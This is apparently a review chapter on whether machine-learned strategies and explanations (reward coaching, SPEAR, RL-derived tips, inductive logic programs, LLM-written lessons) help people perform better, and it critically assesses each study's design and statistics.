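Their example is a grid with a reward of 10 points in the top left corner and 100 in the top right. The program trains a separate policy for each set of rewards the person might know about: both, either one alone, or neither. It then watches the person move and calculates how probable those moves are under each policy. Suppose someone takes two steps left. If the policy trained only on the small reward goes left 90% of the time, the probability of these moves is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the policy trained on both rewards goes left 10% of the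 time, it is 0.01. The program converts these probabilities into a score for each candidate:

score of candidate i = e^(pᵢ) / (e^(p₁) + e^(p₂) + …)

With only these two candidates, the scores are 69% and 31%. This is a cautious reading of the evidence, since Bayes' rule would give the first candidate 99% if both started out equally likely.

The program next simulates where the person is heading, which in this example is the corner worth 10 points. It adds one missing part of the reward at a time, simulates again, and picks the part that raises the score most. If giving advice seems worth the interruption, the program fills in a template with the action the person is about to take, the failure that action will lead to, and the part of the reward responsible.

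The number of candidates doubles with each part of the reward, so ten parts require 1,024 policies. The program also can't represent someone who believes in a reward that doesn't exist.

### A warning with and without a reason

Tabrez and colleagues tested the method with 26 people, who each filled a six-by-six board with coloured blocks alongside a robot arm. No row could contain the same colour twice, and blocks of the same colour could not touch, even diagonally. Before placing each block, players had to put it in a staging area and solve a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to object. If the block would make the board impossible to complete, the robot warned the player. For one group, it also named the rule they would eventually have to break.

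Eight of the ten people who heard only the warning still placed a fatal block, which ended the game. Only two of the ten who also heard the reason did so. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. The other six participants made no such mistakes, so the robot never interrupted them.

People who ignored the bare warning wrote that the move had looked valid to them. One "did not believe it as it did not give details". Of the two who ignored the full explanation, one was too absorbed in the game to take in the words and the other had started to treat the robot as a competitor.

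The result supports giving reasons but doesn't fit the theory behind the method very well. The researchers had taught everyone both rules and checked their understanding with small puzzles before the game. The players therefore knew the reward function but had missed that a legal-looking move would force a violation later. The robot's sentence probably helped by connecting the move to that violation. Nobody played again without the robot, so it is unclear how much they learned, although one player reported having "learnt to think of moves ahead".

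### Choosing the words with SPEAR

Even when a program has identified what information someone lacks, stating it exactly may not help them. For example, a visitor to an office building who hears about a fire near Conference Room 3 may not know where that room is. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021) introduced SPEAR (Single-shot Policy Elicitation for Augmenting Rewards), which chooses a short description that still sends the person the right way.

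Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025), in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, describe the full method. The program first simulates the route that the person will probably take and marks the states that would make it fail, such as burning squares. It has a stock of phrases, each of which is true of certain squares and has a cost, for instance its length. It then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each unknown xⱼ is 1 if the advice includes phrase j and 0 if it doesn't:

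minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L × (overlap with the safe route)

so that at least one chosen phrase covers every marked state

The penalty for using phrase j is cⱼ. The overlap is the number of squares on the safe route that the chosen phrases wrongly describe as dangerous, and L is a large penalty for each such square.

Suppose two squares on the visitor's route are burning, the safe route has 12 squares, each word costs 1 and L is 100:

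| "There is fire…" | Words | Burning squares covered | Safe squares covered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everywhere | 1 | 2 | 12 | 1,201 |
| beside the copier | 3 | 1 | 0 | Not allowed |
| outside Conference Room 3; beside the copier | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| in the central hallway | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

SPEAR would choose the hallway, even though most of it isn't burning. This overstatement does no harm to someone who only needs to get out, but it could mislead a firefighter. If every usable phrase overlaps with the safe route, SPEAR looks for another route that the phrases don't rule out, which may be slightly longer.

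In simulated evacuations, the advice substantially raised the scores of programs standing in for people, but these programs understood every phrase and replanned perfectly. The method can choose among nearly 10,000 phrases in under 50 seconds, while an older exact method needed one or two minutes to choose among ten.

### Facts or instructions

In a first study, 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics ranked three versions of the advice for each of five small tasks. The first version gave numerical coordinates, the second described the exact objects or places, and the third used a looser description, such as "cereals" for a red and a purple cereal box. Nine of the 12 said they would choose the looser version for further tasks. In the two simplest tasks, the participants tended to prefer the coordinates to the exact description.

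The second study is more informative because it tested what people did with the advice. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes gave 38 people the same five tasks and told them that some facts were hidden. Half then got a step-by-step plan, and the other half got information about rewards, such as which coloured squares were bad.

| Outcome | Step-by-step plan | Statement about rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices after the advice, out of 5 | 4.74 | 4.31 |
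| Tasks whose facts they then knew, out of 5 | 1.82 | 4.11 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.66 | 5.83 |
| Mental load, from 1 to 7 | 2.73 | 3.56 |

The differences in knowledge and trust were significant, but the differences in choices and mental load were not. So people could follow a plan almost perfectly without understanding why it worked. One participant wrote that they had followed the directions and "ignored what I first selected".

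The statements about rewards contained the facts that the other group had to guess, so the gap in knowledge is less impressive than it looks. A fairer test would have moved the starting point or the goal and removed the advice. People who knew which squares were bad could then have worked out a new route, but a plan for the old route would have been useless. The study also gave everyone in a group the same advice, so it didn't test whether SPEAR can work out what an individual believes.

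### One tip for every player

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game in which the player manages a kitchen and has to get four burgers served as fast as possible. Someone must chop the meat for each burger, cook it and plate it, in that order. The three simulated workers have different strengths, which players discover by assigning them tasks:

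| Worker | Steps to chop | Steps to cook | Steps to plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The best possible time is 20 steps. In a harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds and the best time becomes 34.

To find a tip, the researchers first recorded people playing without advice. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning and estimated its future scores, Q(s, a). Each time step costs one point, so Q is minus the number of steps still needed. For every candidate tip, their program goes through the recorded games and replaces the player's action wherever the tip applies:

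gain = average per game of Σ [Q(s, tip's action) − Q(s, player's action)]

Suppose that in 100 games, 60 players make a cooking mistake that adds three steps and 90 make a plating mistake that adds one. Fixing the cooking mistake would save 1.8 steps per game and fixing the plating mistake 0.9, so the program chooses the cooking tip even though the plating mistake is more common. The calculation assumes that players will still reach roughly the same states after hearing the tip. This assumption removes the need to test every tip on new people.

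For the kitchen without a chef, the program chose "Server should cook twice", with a predicted saving of 2.3 steps. Having the server cook two of the four burgers instead of one helps because it frees the sous-chef to chop and plate. The cooking itself finishes no sooner, since the sous-chef takes 24 steps to cook three burgers and the server takes 24 steps to cook two. The advice sounds wrong because the server is the slowest cook and players have just learned never to let the server cook.

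The researchers compared this tip with no tip and with two alternatives. One was the tip that earlier players had most often chosen from a list, "Server should cook once". The other, "Sous-chef should plate twice", came from a simpler program that looked for frequent differences between players and the trained policy without considering how much they mattered. In all, 1,011 people completed this version. The tip stayed on the screen for all four rounds without the chef. Their *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* gives the average times:

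| Tip | First round without chef | Last round | Perfect last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.73 | 37.82 | Under 1% |
| Server should cook twice | 38.19 | 37.14 | 19% |
| Server should cook once | 38.26 | 37.62 | Under 1% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.74 | 38.37 | Under 1% |

The program's tip did significantly better than each alternative. The average gain over no tip was only 0.68 steps, well below the prediction, but almost nobody played perfectly without the program's tip. The plating tip made people slower, although it is part of the best strategy. In the easier version with the chef, which 1,317 people completed, the program's tip was "Chef should never plate". With that tip, 35% of people played a perfect last round, compared with 24% without a tip.

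For the harder version, these comparisons include only about half of the 1,965 people who started. The rest dropped out or didn't meet the researchers' criteria, which excluded anyone who took more than 45 steps in a round. If a tip affected who dropped out or was excluded, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

### What players did with the tip

Bastani and colleagues also checked whether players found parts of the strategy that the tip didn't mention. Players who saw "Server should cook twice" were more likely than the control group to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop only once. Players who saw the plating tip mostly followed it but didn't discover that the server should cook twice.

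Some of this may follow from the tip itself rather than from any new insight. A server who is busy cooking has less time to chop and plate, so the sous-chef has to do more of both. But a perfect round also depends on the order of the tasks, and the 19% who managed one had to work out that order themselves.

Many players resisted the program's tip at first. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds but stayed below the share who followed the earlier players' tip. The earlier players' tip was easy to accept because it changed little, since people given no tip had the server cook once about as often. Sinchaisri, Bastani and Bastani's slides for *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* report that 23% of comments on the program's tip were positive and 33% negative, compared with 26% and 17% for the earlier players' tip. One player ignored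 the program's tip because it "seemed counter intuitive", had trouble, then tried it and "came out ahead". Another never "figure[d] out how to incorporate it successfully".

A follow-up with 1,496 people tested whether more compliance would lead to better play. Some players got the maximum bonus in the first two rounds without the chef if the server cooked twice, some read that most of the best players followed the tip, and some got both:

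| Added to the tip | Increase in compliance, last round | Steps saved, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 18% | 0.4 |
| Message about the best players | 8% | −0.2 |
| Both | 13% | 0.01 |

The improvement in time was statistically significant only for the payment group, and only in a one-sided test (p = 0.03). Paying people got them to follow the tip but didn't show them how to reorganise the rest of the kitchen around it. Introducing the tip gradually, with an intermediate step before the full version, didn't meaningfully raise compliance.

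### How much fits in a sentence

The kitchen tip and reward coaching address different mistakes. Every kitchen player knew the goal was to finish quickly, so a program that looks for missing rewards would have found none. The players needed help with planning. The tip gives them one result of good planning, chosen for the weaker players in the records, and doesn't help anyone who already lets the server cook twice. Reward coaching can respond to an individual's mistake as it happens, but only if the program has the right explanation for it.

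A fact about rewards can be enough when the person already knows how to act on it. Someone who hears that the hallway is on fire, for example, knows how to walk to another exit. The kitchen task is harder. Bastani and colleagues list eight features of the best schedule without the chef, and the tip covers only one. Adding more tips didn't solve this, because players in pilot tests couldn't put combinations of tips into practice, even when the combinations were part of the best strategy. Rules learned as logic programs can express more of a strategy than one sentence can, and feedback on planning steps can correct how people look ahead.

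Whether people follow advice they don't understand seems to depend on what they believed beforehand. In the SPEAR study, participants knew they were missing facts, so they had little reason to prefer their own first choice to the plan. The block players saw nothing wrong with their moves, and most ignored a warning that gave no reason. Kitchen players also doubted their tip, but a bad round cost them only part of a bonus and they could try again, whereas the block players' game ended at the first fatal mistake.

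## Rules learned by a program and taught to players of a simple game

The kitchen tip left out most of the best strategy. A program that learns a strategy as a set of written rules can output the whole strategy, but people may not be able to learn the rules and play by them. Donald Michie wanted researchers to test whether people can.

### Three standards for a learning program

Michie set out three standards for machine learning in 1988, as Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) recount in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that a person can read. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would have by studying the same data on their own.

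Most modern machine learning, including neural networks, meets only the weak standard. A program that produces readable rules meets the strong standard, even if no reader gets better at the task. Showing that a program meets the ultra-strong standard requires an experiment on people. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt at such an experiment in the three decades after Michie proposed the standard.

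### Learning rules from examples

Their own programs use inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules instead of numerical weights. The user supplies background knowledge and examples, usually some that fit the concept and some that don't. The program looks for rules that explain the examples "within the context of the background knowledge" (*XAI-LAW*, 2026).

A family tree shows how this works. Suppose the background knowledge lists who is the father or mother of whom, and the examples say that Jake is a grandparent of Ted but not of Alice. With enough examples like these, the program can learn three rules:

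`grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).`

`parent(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).`

`parent(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma between two conditions means "and". Under the first rule, then, X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The background knowledge had no concept of a parent, so the program invented one, though it would give the concept a name like `p1`. Defining great-grandparents would take eight rules without the invented concept and three with it.

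King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes an early use of inductive logic programming in drug design, where programs learned how a molecule's structure affects its binding to an enzyme. The method can also approximate a policy that another program has already learned. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extract rules from trained agents and measure, among other things, how well the rules match the agents' behaviour. They deliberately chose measures that don't depend on users, so they didn't test whether anyone could learn the policy from the rules.

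Muggleton and colleagues used the grandparent relation for the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They disguised it as a made-up chemistry problem and tested 43 cognitive science students who could already read logic programs. Of the 22 students who first tried to work out the rules from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 correctly answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions about new cases before they saw the rules the program had learned, and 5.24 afterwards. Another 21, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33.

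The fairest comparison is between the 1.76 and the 4.33, because the first group's later score also benefited from practice. The gap is still large, at 25% correct against 62%. The first average leaves out the student who found the rules, but including that perfect score would raise it only to about 2.0. The students may, however, have been able to look at the rules as they answered, as in another experiment in the same paper, where the page with the questions showed the rules again. If so, they never had to use the rules from memory. The students also had to classify cases, whereas a game strategy requires choosing moves whose benefits come later.

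### Noughts and crosses in disguise

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, moved on to a game. Their program, MIPlain, learned to win at noughts and crosses. It could use the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks on a line whose third square is empty. Its rule for winning in two moves, with a helper rule written in, is

`win_2(A, B) :- move(A, B), number_of_pairs(B, x, 2), number_of_pairs(B, o, 0).`

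In English, X should move from board A to a board B on which X has two pairs and O has none. Suppose X holds the top-left and bottom-right corners, and O holds the centre and the top-right corner. O is threatening to complete a diagonal. Taking the bottom-left corner blocks the diagonal and gives X one pair in the left column and another in the bottom row. O can block only one pair, so X wins on the next move. The rule requires O to have no pairs because O could otherwise win at once instead of blocking.

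The rule for winning in three moves builds on the two-move rule and contains four conditions about pairs when written out in full. Roughly, X makes a single pair that O has to block, chosen so that the two-move rule applies afterwards. For example, if X holds the top-left corner and O the top-middle square, X can take the centre. O must block in the bottom-right corner, and X then takes the middle-left square to get two pairs.

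Most adults already know noughts and crosses, so the researchers also built the Island Game, which has the same structure but looks different. Nine territories lie on three islands, and each territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Three of the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses become islands and the other five become resources, so the winning combinations no longer appear as lines.

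### When an explanation should help

Ai and colleagues define the explanatory effect as a difference between two groups:

explanatory effect = average score with examples and explanations − average score with examples alone

If people who study only the examples get 60% of new questions right and people who also see explanations get 70%, the effect is 10 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanations made people less accurate. This comparison is fairer than Lee's experiment with numerical weights because both groups see the same examples.

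The researchers also have a theory of when the effect should be positive, called the cognitive window. It develops Michie's idea that people can use only programs that balance how much they must remember against how much they must compute.

According to the theory, an explanation does harm if the rules are too large for people to learn. The theory treats a learner as someone searching through possible sets of rules, whose number is

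mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of rules, m is the number of templates a rule can follow, p is the number of concepts available and j is the number of conditions in each rule. With two templates, four concepts and two conditions, a single rule can take 2 × 4³ = 128 forms. Two rules together can take 16,384 forms, and four can take about 268 million. Each group of people is supposed to have a limit beyond which the search fails, but the theory doesn't predict where that limit is.

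An explanation also fails to help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it. The researchers estimate this work by counting the symbols a computer has to handle when it runs the rule. A board costs 10 symbols, and every name or unknown costs 1. The paper's calculation for finding one move is:

| Step | Symbols | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which board a move could lead to | Name of the relation, current board, unknown | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
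| Find an answer | Name of the relation, current board, new board | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| Record success | "True" | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

The same method gives a rough symbol count for the two-move rule. Checking that X has two pairs adds 13 symbols (the name of the check, the board, the player and the number), and checking that O has none adds another 13. A good move therefore takes about 60 symbols. A player who doesn't count pairs has to look ahead. In the corner example, O has four possible replies, and X needs a winning answer to each. These eight further moves take at least 21 symbols each, which brings the total above 200. The rule saves a lot of work here and should help.

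Ai's slides for *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* similarly contrast two programs. The older, MIGO, learns to look ahead through the opponent's replies, while MIPlain has extra background knowledge and learns a smaller program that takes less work to run. This advantage disappears for wins in one move, where the theory predicts no benefit because the rule is to make the winning move, which people would do anyway.

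Symbol counts give only a crude estimate of human effort. A person can see two crosses in a row at a glance but may have to search for two matching resources on different islands. The formula gives the same estimate for both because the two games have the same structure.

### What happened in the trials

The researchers first tried ordinary noughts and crosses with undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. They found that explanations had no consistent effect in any group. They suggest that the adults already played too well to improve much, and that the pupils had trouble taking in so much information.

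In the Island Game, all participants learned the rules and the concept of a pair, and played a practice game. They then chose the best move in 15 positions, five each that could be won in one, two and three moves. The lesson was nine more questions, each with two possible moves, and participants found out which move was right. One group also got text and pictures explaining why the right move worked and what would go wrong after the other. The final test used rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions.

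The text followed MIPlain's rules, but the researchers adjusted the wording by hand. (When Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models write the explanations for a different task, people learned no more than they did by themselves.)

Ninety people took part online, and the main analysis covers 58 whose first scores were close to the average, 29 in each group:

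| Type of position | Result for people who saw explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No better than the self-taught group |
| Win in two moves | Better than the self-taught group (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Performance fell after the lesson (p = 0.005) |

The cognitive window predicts this pattern. The one-move rule saves no work, the two-move rule saves a lot and is short enough to learn, and the three-move rule is too large.

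Some participants also described their strategy for six of their own moves. The researchers counted a description as high quality if it was unambiguous and contained every condition of the program's rule in the right order, or explained how the conditions lead to a win. The table shows how many descriptions met this standard:

| Group | Win in one | Win in two | Win in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, self-taught | 9 of 28 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 29 |
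| Online, with explanations | 8 of 24 | 2 of 37 | 0 of 29 |
| Students, self-taught | 6 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Students, with explanations | 9 of 12 | 9 of 23 | 0 of 19 |

Explanations seem to have helped some students state the two-move rule, although the scoring favours people who had just read the program's version of it. Online participants could hardly ever state the rule, with or without explanations, so if explanations improved their play, most of them still could not say what they had learned. The researchers preferred to ask about moves that a participant had got wrong or hesitated over, so these results probably understate people's understanding.

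### How well the results support the theory

Choosing people by their first scores does not in itself bias the comparison, because the researchers measured those scores before anyone saw an explanation. But it limits the result to players of middling ability. The researchers could also have chosen a different cut-off, which would have produced a different sample and perhaps different p-values.

Of the two main findings, the benefit for wins in two moves is less certain than the decline for wins in three moves. If the benefit's p-value of 0.028 comes from an ordinary two-sided t-test, the groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a useful gain. But the researchers tested three types of position, and a simple correction for three tests would require a p-value below about 0.017. The decline meets this threshold, but the benefit does not.

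The researchers define an explanation as harmful if people who see it do worse than people who teach themselves. The p-value of 0.005, though, appears to be for a decline within the group that saw the explanation, from before the lesson to after it. The two groups started out equal on these positions, so a decline in only one of them would point to harm, but directly testing the difference between the groups would give better evidence.

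Besides the size of the rule, wins in three moves differ from wins in two by having harder positions and longer explanations. Learners may also have remembered only part of what they read. A player with a single mark on the board can't make two pairs in one move, so one who remembers only the two-move rule will look for a move that doesn't exist. The researchers could have separated these possibilities by teaching the same positions with a shorter and a longer set of rules.

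Ai and colleagues derived the theory's limit on size from the same experiment that was supposed to test the theory. When describing wins in three moves, online participants rarely mentioned more than one of the four conditions about pairs, and students rarely more than two. Ai and colleagues concluded that the online group could search through sets of up to two rules and the students through sets of up to four. They found that the three-move rule exceeded what people could recall, and counted the decline as support for the theory. A proper test would use these limits to predict the results for new people and a new game.

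The experiment with students can't provide that test because its comparison group is too small to estimate the effect of explanations. Only 13 students took part, and several others left during the experiment. The analysis of performance covers nine of the 13, two who taught themselves and seven who saw explanations.

The prediction that some explanations won't help is also too easy to confirm. The researchers accept it when they find no significant benefit, but experiments with small groups often miss a real benefit.

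### Teaching merging before sorting

If a large rule is hard to learn all at once, teaching part of it first may help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* using merge sort, a way to sort items with few comparisons.

Merging combines two ordered rows by repeatedly comparing their first items and taking the smaller, until one row is empty. Merge sort starts with single items and keeps merging. Given 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, it first makes the ordered pairs 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3. It then merges the first two pairs into 2–4–5–6 and merges the result with 1–3. This takes nine comparisons, while comparing every number with every other would take 15.

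The researchers' program learned rules for both merging and sorting. If it already knew how to merge, it needed three rules to sort, drawing on eight concepts. Otherwise it needed five rules, drawing on six concepts. By the theory's measure, knowing how to merge makes the search for sorting rules much smaller (8³ = 512 compared with 6⁵ = 7,776). The researchers expected that knowing how to merge would also help people learn to sort.

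Participants sorted fruit by weight using a balance scale, so they couldn't read off the order of the numbers. A robot called Alice taught merging and a robot called Bob taught sorting. Half the participants learned merging first and half sorting first. In each half, some saw explanations of merging based on the program's rules, and the others saw only whether their answers were right. Nobody got explanations of sorting. During practice, participants saw how many comparisons Bob had needed and tried to use fewer.

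The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the results of the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were within one standard deviation of the average. This left 19 or 20 people in each of the four groups. The sorting score measured how closely a participant's order matched the correct one. For example, an answer of 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scored 0.657 out of 1.

People who had learned merging first sorted significantly better (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations made no significant difference to either merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had predicted that explanations wouldn't help with merging, reasoning that the program's rules save no work over how people would merge anyway.

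People who learned sorting first may have done worse on the sorting test simply because their practice was less recent. The sorting test always came last, so they had a lesson and a test on merging between practice and test, while people who learned merging first had at most a short break. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but point out that participants also changed how they sorted, which better recall alone would not explain. A group that did an unrelated task between sorting practice and the final test would have shown how much the delay mattered.

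### Did people rediscover merge sort?

To identify people's methods, the researchers compared the sequence of weighings in each attempt with those of 24 versions of known sorting algorithms. Besides merge sort, these included quick sort, which divides the items into those lighter and heavier than a chosen one and then sorts each part, and insertion sort, which puts one item at a time into its place among those already sorted. Dictionary sort resembles insertion sort but finds the right place by repeatedly halving the range. In each group, a different method grew the most between practice and the test:

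| First lesson | Explanations of merging | Method | People who used it at least once | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Yes | Quick sort | 7, then 13 of 20 | 17.5%, then 23.8% |
| Merging | No | Merge sort | 2, then 9 of 20 | 2.5%, then 10.0% |
| Sorting | Yes | Dictionary sort | 4, then 10 of 20 | 5.0%, then 13.8% |
| Sorting | No | Insertion sort | 7, then 18 of 19 | 18.4%, then 24.3% |

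Ai and colleagues report significant increases in the number of people using quick sort, merge sort and insertion sort. They conclude that teaching merging first led novices to rediscover efficient methods, and that explanations helped them adopt a method that worked better. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, attempts that resembled quick sort scored 0.834 on average, compared with 0.729 for other attempts (p = 0.043).

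The number of people who used each method at least once exaggerates the change, because practice had four sorting questions and the test had eight. If each person in the first group had a constant 17.5% chance of using quick sort on each question, about 11 of the 20 would use it at least once in four questions and about 16 in eight, an increase of five with no change in approach. The actual increase was six. The same problem affects the large rise in the number of people using insertion sort, since the method's share of attempts grew by only about six percentage points.

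The evidence for merge sort is stronger. The group used it in 2 of 80 attempts in practice and 16 of 160 in the test. At a constant 2.5% per question, the number of users would have risen from about two to about four, but it rose to nine. Some people probably began to combine what they had learned about merging with sorting, as a note at the beginning had encouraged them to do. As the researchers also point out, the matching can't show whether they had the whole method in mind or only made similar comparisons.

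But this group had seen no explanations. Among people who learned merging first with explanations, only 2.5% of attempts in the test resembled merge sort. In the group without explanations, the attempts that resembled merge sort did not score significantly better than the rest (0.872 against 0.827).

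## Explanations written by language models

In the experiments with the Island Game and merge sort, researchers turned the learned rules into readable explanations by hand, and they would have to write new ones for every new task. A language model can put almost any program into plain English. In 2025, Ai and colleagues tested whether people learn from such explanations. The strategy they taught was active learning, which means choosing the test whose result will be most informative.

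### Choosing the first test

Participants looked for the one broken gate in a drawing of an electrical circuit. Current flows from batteries through numbered gates to a lightbulb, which is dark because of the broken gate. Participants tested the circuit by connecting extra power at a marked point. In a simple row of gates, if the bulb lights up, the broken gate is before that point; otherwise, it is after it.

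Suppose one of eight gates in a row is broken, and each is equally likely to be the broken one. A test after the fourth gate narrows the fault to four gates, whatever the result. A second test narrows it to two, and a third finds it. A test after the first gate finds the fault one time in eight but otherwise leaves seven gates, so the average number left is 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 7 = 6.25. Halving the possibilities each time always takes three tests, while checking the gates one by one takes 4.4 on average and sometimes seven.

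| How the test splits eight suspects | Average number left | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 6.25 | 0.54 bits |
| 2 and 6 | 5 | 0.81 bits |
| 3 and 5 | 4.25 | 0.95 bits |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 bit |

The last column is the expected fall in entropy, which PPS also used to choose its questions.

Branching circuits are harder, because each gate needs current from all its incoming cables. Suppose gates 1 and 2 feed gate 3, which feeds gates 4 and 5, and both of those feed the bulb. Extra power after gate 3 replaces the first three gates, so the test separates them from the other two. Extra power after gate 1 replaces only that gate, because gate 3 still needs current from gate 2, so the test separates one gate from the other four. To count correctly, a learner has to find the gates whose current can reach the bulb only through the test point.

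### From a program to a lesson

Hopper, an inductive logic programming system, learned the strategy as five small programs, each from a single circuit. The first finds the gates whose current passes only through a given point. The other four divide the gates into two groups, count them, find the most even split and pick the matching test.

Two language models trained on code, Qwen2.5 Coder and StarCoder 2, then described each program in plain English. DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined these descriptions into an explanation for people without a technical background. Finally, R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini graded the explanations from 1 to 10, using expert-written explanations as reference answers.

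The judges generally preferred these explanations to ones that R1 or Claude wrote without the coding models. The judges also preferred them to the hand-made templates from the Island Game and merge sort experiments. That comparison may be unfair to the templates, which learners had seen with pictures.

The judges also gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to a wrong explanation, in which the reader follows one path from the battery to the bulb and counts the gates before and after each test point. In the five-gate circuit, a test after gate 1 splits the gates into one and four, and a test after gate 3 splits them into three and two. If the path runs through gates 1, 3 and 4, however, the two tests look equally good, because the reader counts one gate before the first test and two after it, and two before the second test and one after it.

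Ai and colleagues therefore checked the best-rated quarter of the explanations by hand and chose one for each of three lessons. But the one for dividing the suspects seems to get the key relation backwards. The strategy groups the gates that send all their current through the test point, while the explanation describes gates that receive all their power from it. Both descriptions split a simple row of gates the same way, but in the five-gate circuit no gate gets all its power from the point after gate 1, so someone who followed the explanation literally would put all five gates in one group.

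The explanations were also long. The one for choosing a test has about 320 words and introduces four named tools, such as a "Group Size Calculator". The expert used 38 words and advised choosing the test for which "the smaller group is largest". The researchers had asked the models for concise explanations, but also for a new name for every relevant program. They asked the judges to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, which may have encouraged high marks for long answers.

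### The trial

Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took very long to answer the questions. Of the remaining 144 participants, 40 learned only from examples with feedback, 62 also got the machine-written explanations, and 42 also got the expert-written ones. Both groups with explanations also saw highlights in the feedback.

The lessons used only circuits. Afterwards, without the explanations, everyone chose the first test in 15 new problems. Five involved circuits, five involved a clogged water system, and five involved finding a number in an ordered list. The last two tasks measured transfer, because the water system works like the circuits and searching a list is like searching a single row of gates.

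An answer's score was the information gained divided by the most that any available test could gain. This scale is lenient. In the five-gate circuit, the best split gains 0.97 bits and the split into one and four gains 0.72 bits, so the worse choice still scores 0.74 out of 1.

The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, which prevents them from choosing a favourable comparison after seeing the data. They found no significant effect on any task. They then explored subgroups, starting with people who had done well on the first trial:

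| Analysis | Registered in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, circuits | Yes | No significant difference between the groups (p = 0.32) |
| Everyone, water system | Yes | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| Everyone, ordered lists | Yes | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |
| 56 good starters, circuits | No | Expert text beat self-learning (d = 1.08, p = 0.046) and machine text (d = 0.97, p = 0.038) |
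| Good starters who read for longer, lists | No | Expert text beat self-learning (d = 1.35, p = 0.046) and machine text (d = 1.31, p = 0.046) |
| Good starters who read quickly, hard water problems | No | Expert text beat machine text (d = 0.93, p = 0.046); the gap to self-learning narrowly missed significance (d = 1.26, p = 0.052) |

Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and a value of 1 is large. Among the good starters, people with the machine's text did no better on circuits than people who taught themselves (p = 0.75).

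The null result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. With groups of 40 and 62, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The self-taught group also saw much of the strategy explained. Just before the circuit problems, everyone saw a worked example which explained that two tests were equally good because either result would leave two suspects.

The subgroup results are much weaker evidence than their effect sizes suggest. There were only about 19 good starters per group (56 in total), and about nine after splitting them again by reading time. The subgroup with the favourable result also differs between tasks, with longer readers in one and quick readers in another. The "first trial" appears to be the first test problem, which people answered after the lessons. If so, the explanations may have influenced who counted as a good starter, and the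 groups being compared are no longer random.

Ai and colleagues conclude that the machine's explanations were too complex for the task, which fits their earlier theory of the cognitive window. This is plausible, but the machine's text differed from the expert's in accuracy as well as length, at least in the lesson on dividing the suspects. Testing a shortened and corrected version of the machine's text would help separate the two causes.

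They also conclude that judges' scores don't predict how much people learn. The trial only partly supports this, because the judges had compared the machine's text with templates and other machine-written text, using the expert explanations as model answers. It does show that an explanation these judges rate highly may teach people nothing, and may even be wrong.

### Predicting a move with the explanation at hand

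In a different experiment, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a large benefit from machine-written explanations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* explains agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The method is "model-agnostic", meaning it needs only a record of what the agent does in each state, so it works for any kind of policy.

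The method first fits a decision tree to the agent's behaviour. The tree reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. A language model then turns the questions that led to an action into a short explanation. Suppose the engineer drives past visible rubble, and all the questions leading to that action are about unexplored rooms. The language model can then infer that this engineer explores first and clears rubble later. Without the tree, GPT-4 tended to assume that the engineer wanted to clear the rubble as soon as possible.

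In the study, 29 people watched an agent and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The table compares the odds of a correct prediction with the tree-based explanation to the odds in the other conditions:

| Tree-based explanation compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.01 |
| A language model's explanation based on samples of the agent's behaviour | 14.15 |
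| The tree's questions, written out with a fixed template | 18.14 |

The figure of 14.15 therefore compares the two explanations with each other, not with having no explanation. If 40% of predictions were correct without an explanation, these ratios would imply about 73% with the tree-based explanation and 16% with the one based on samples. The figure is so large partly because the explanation based on samples misled people badly.

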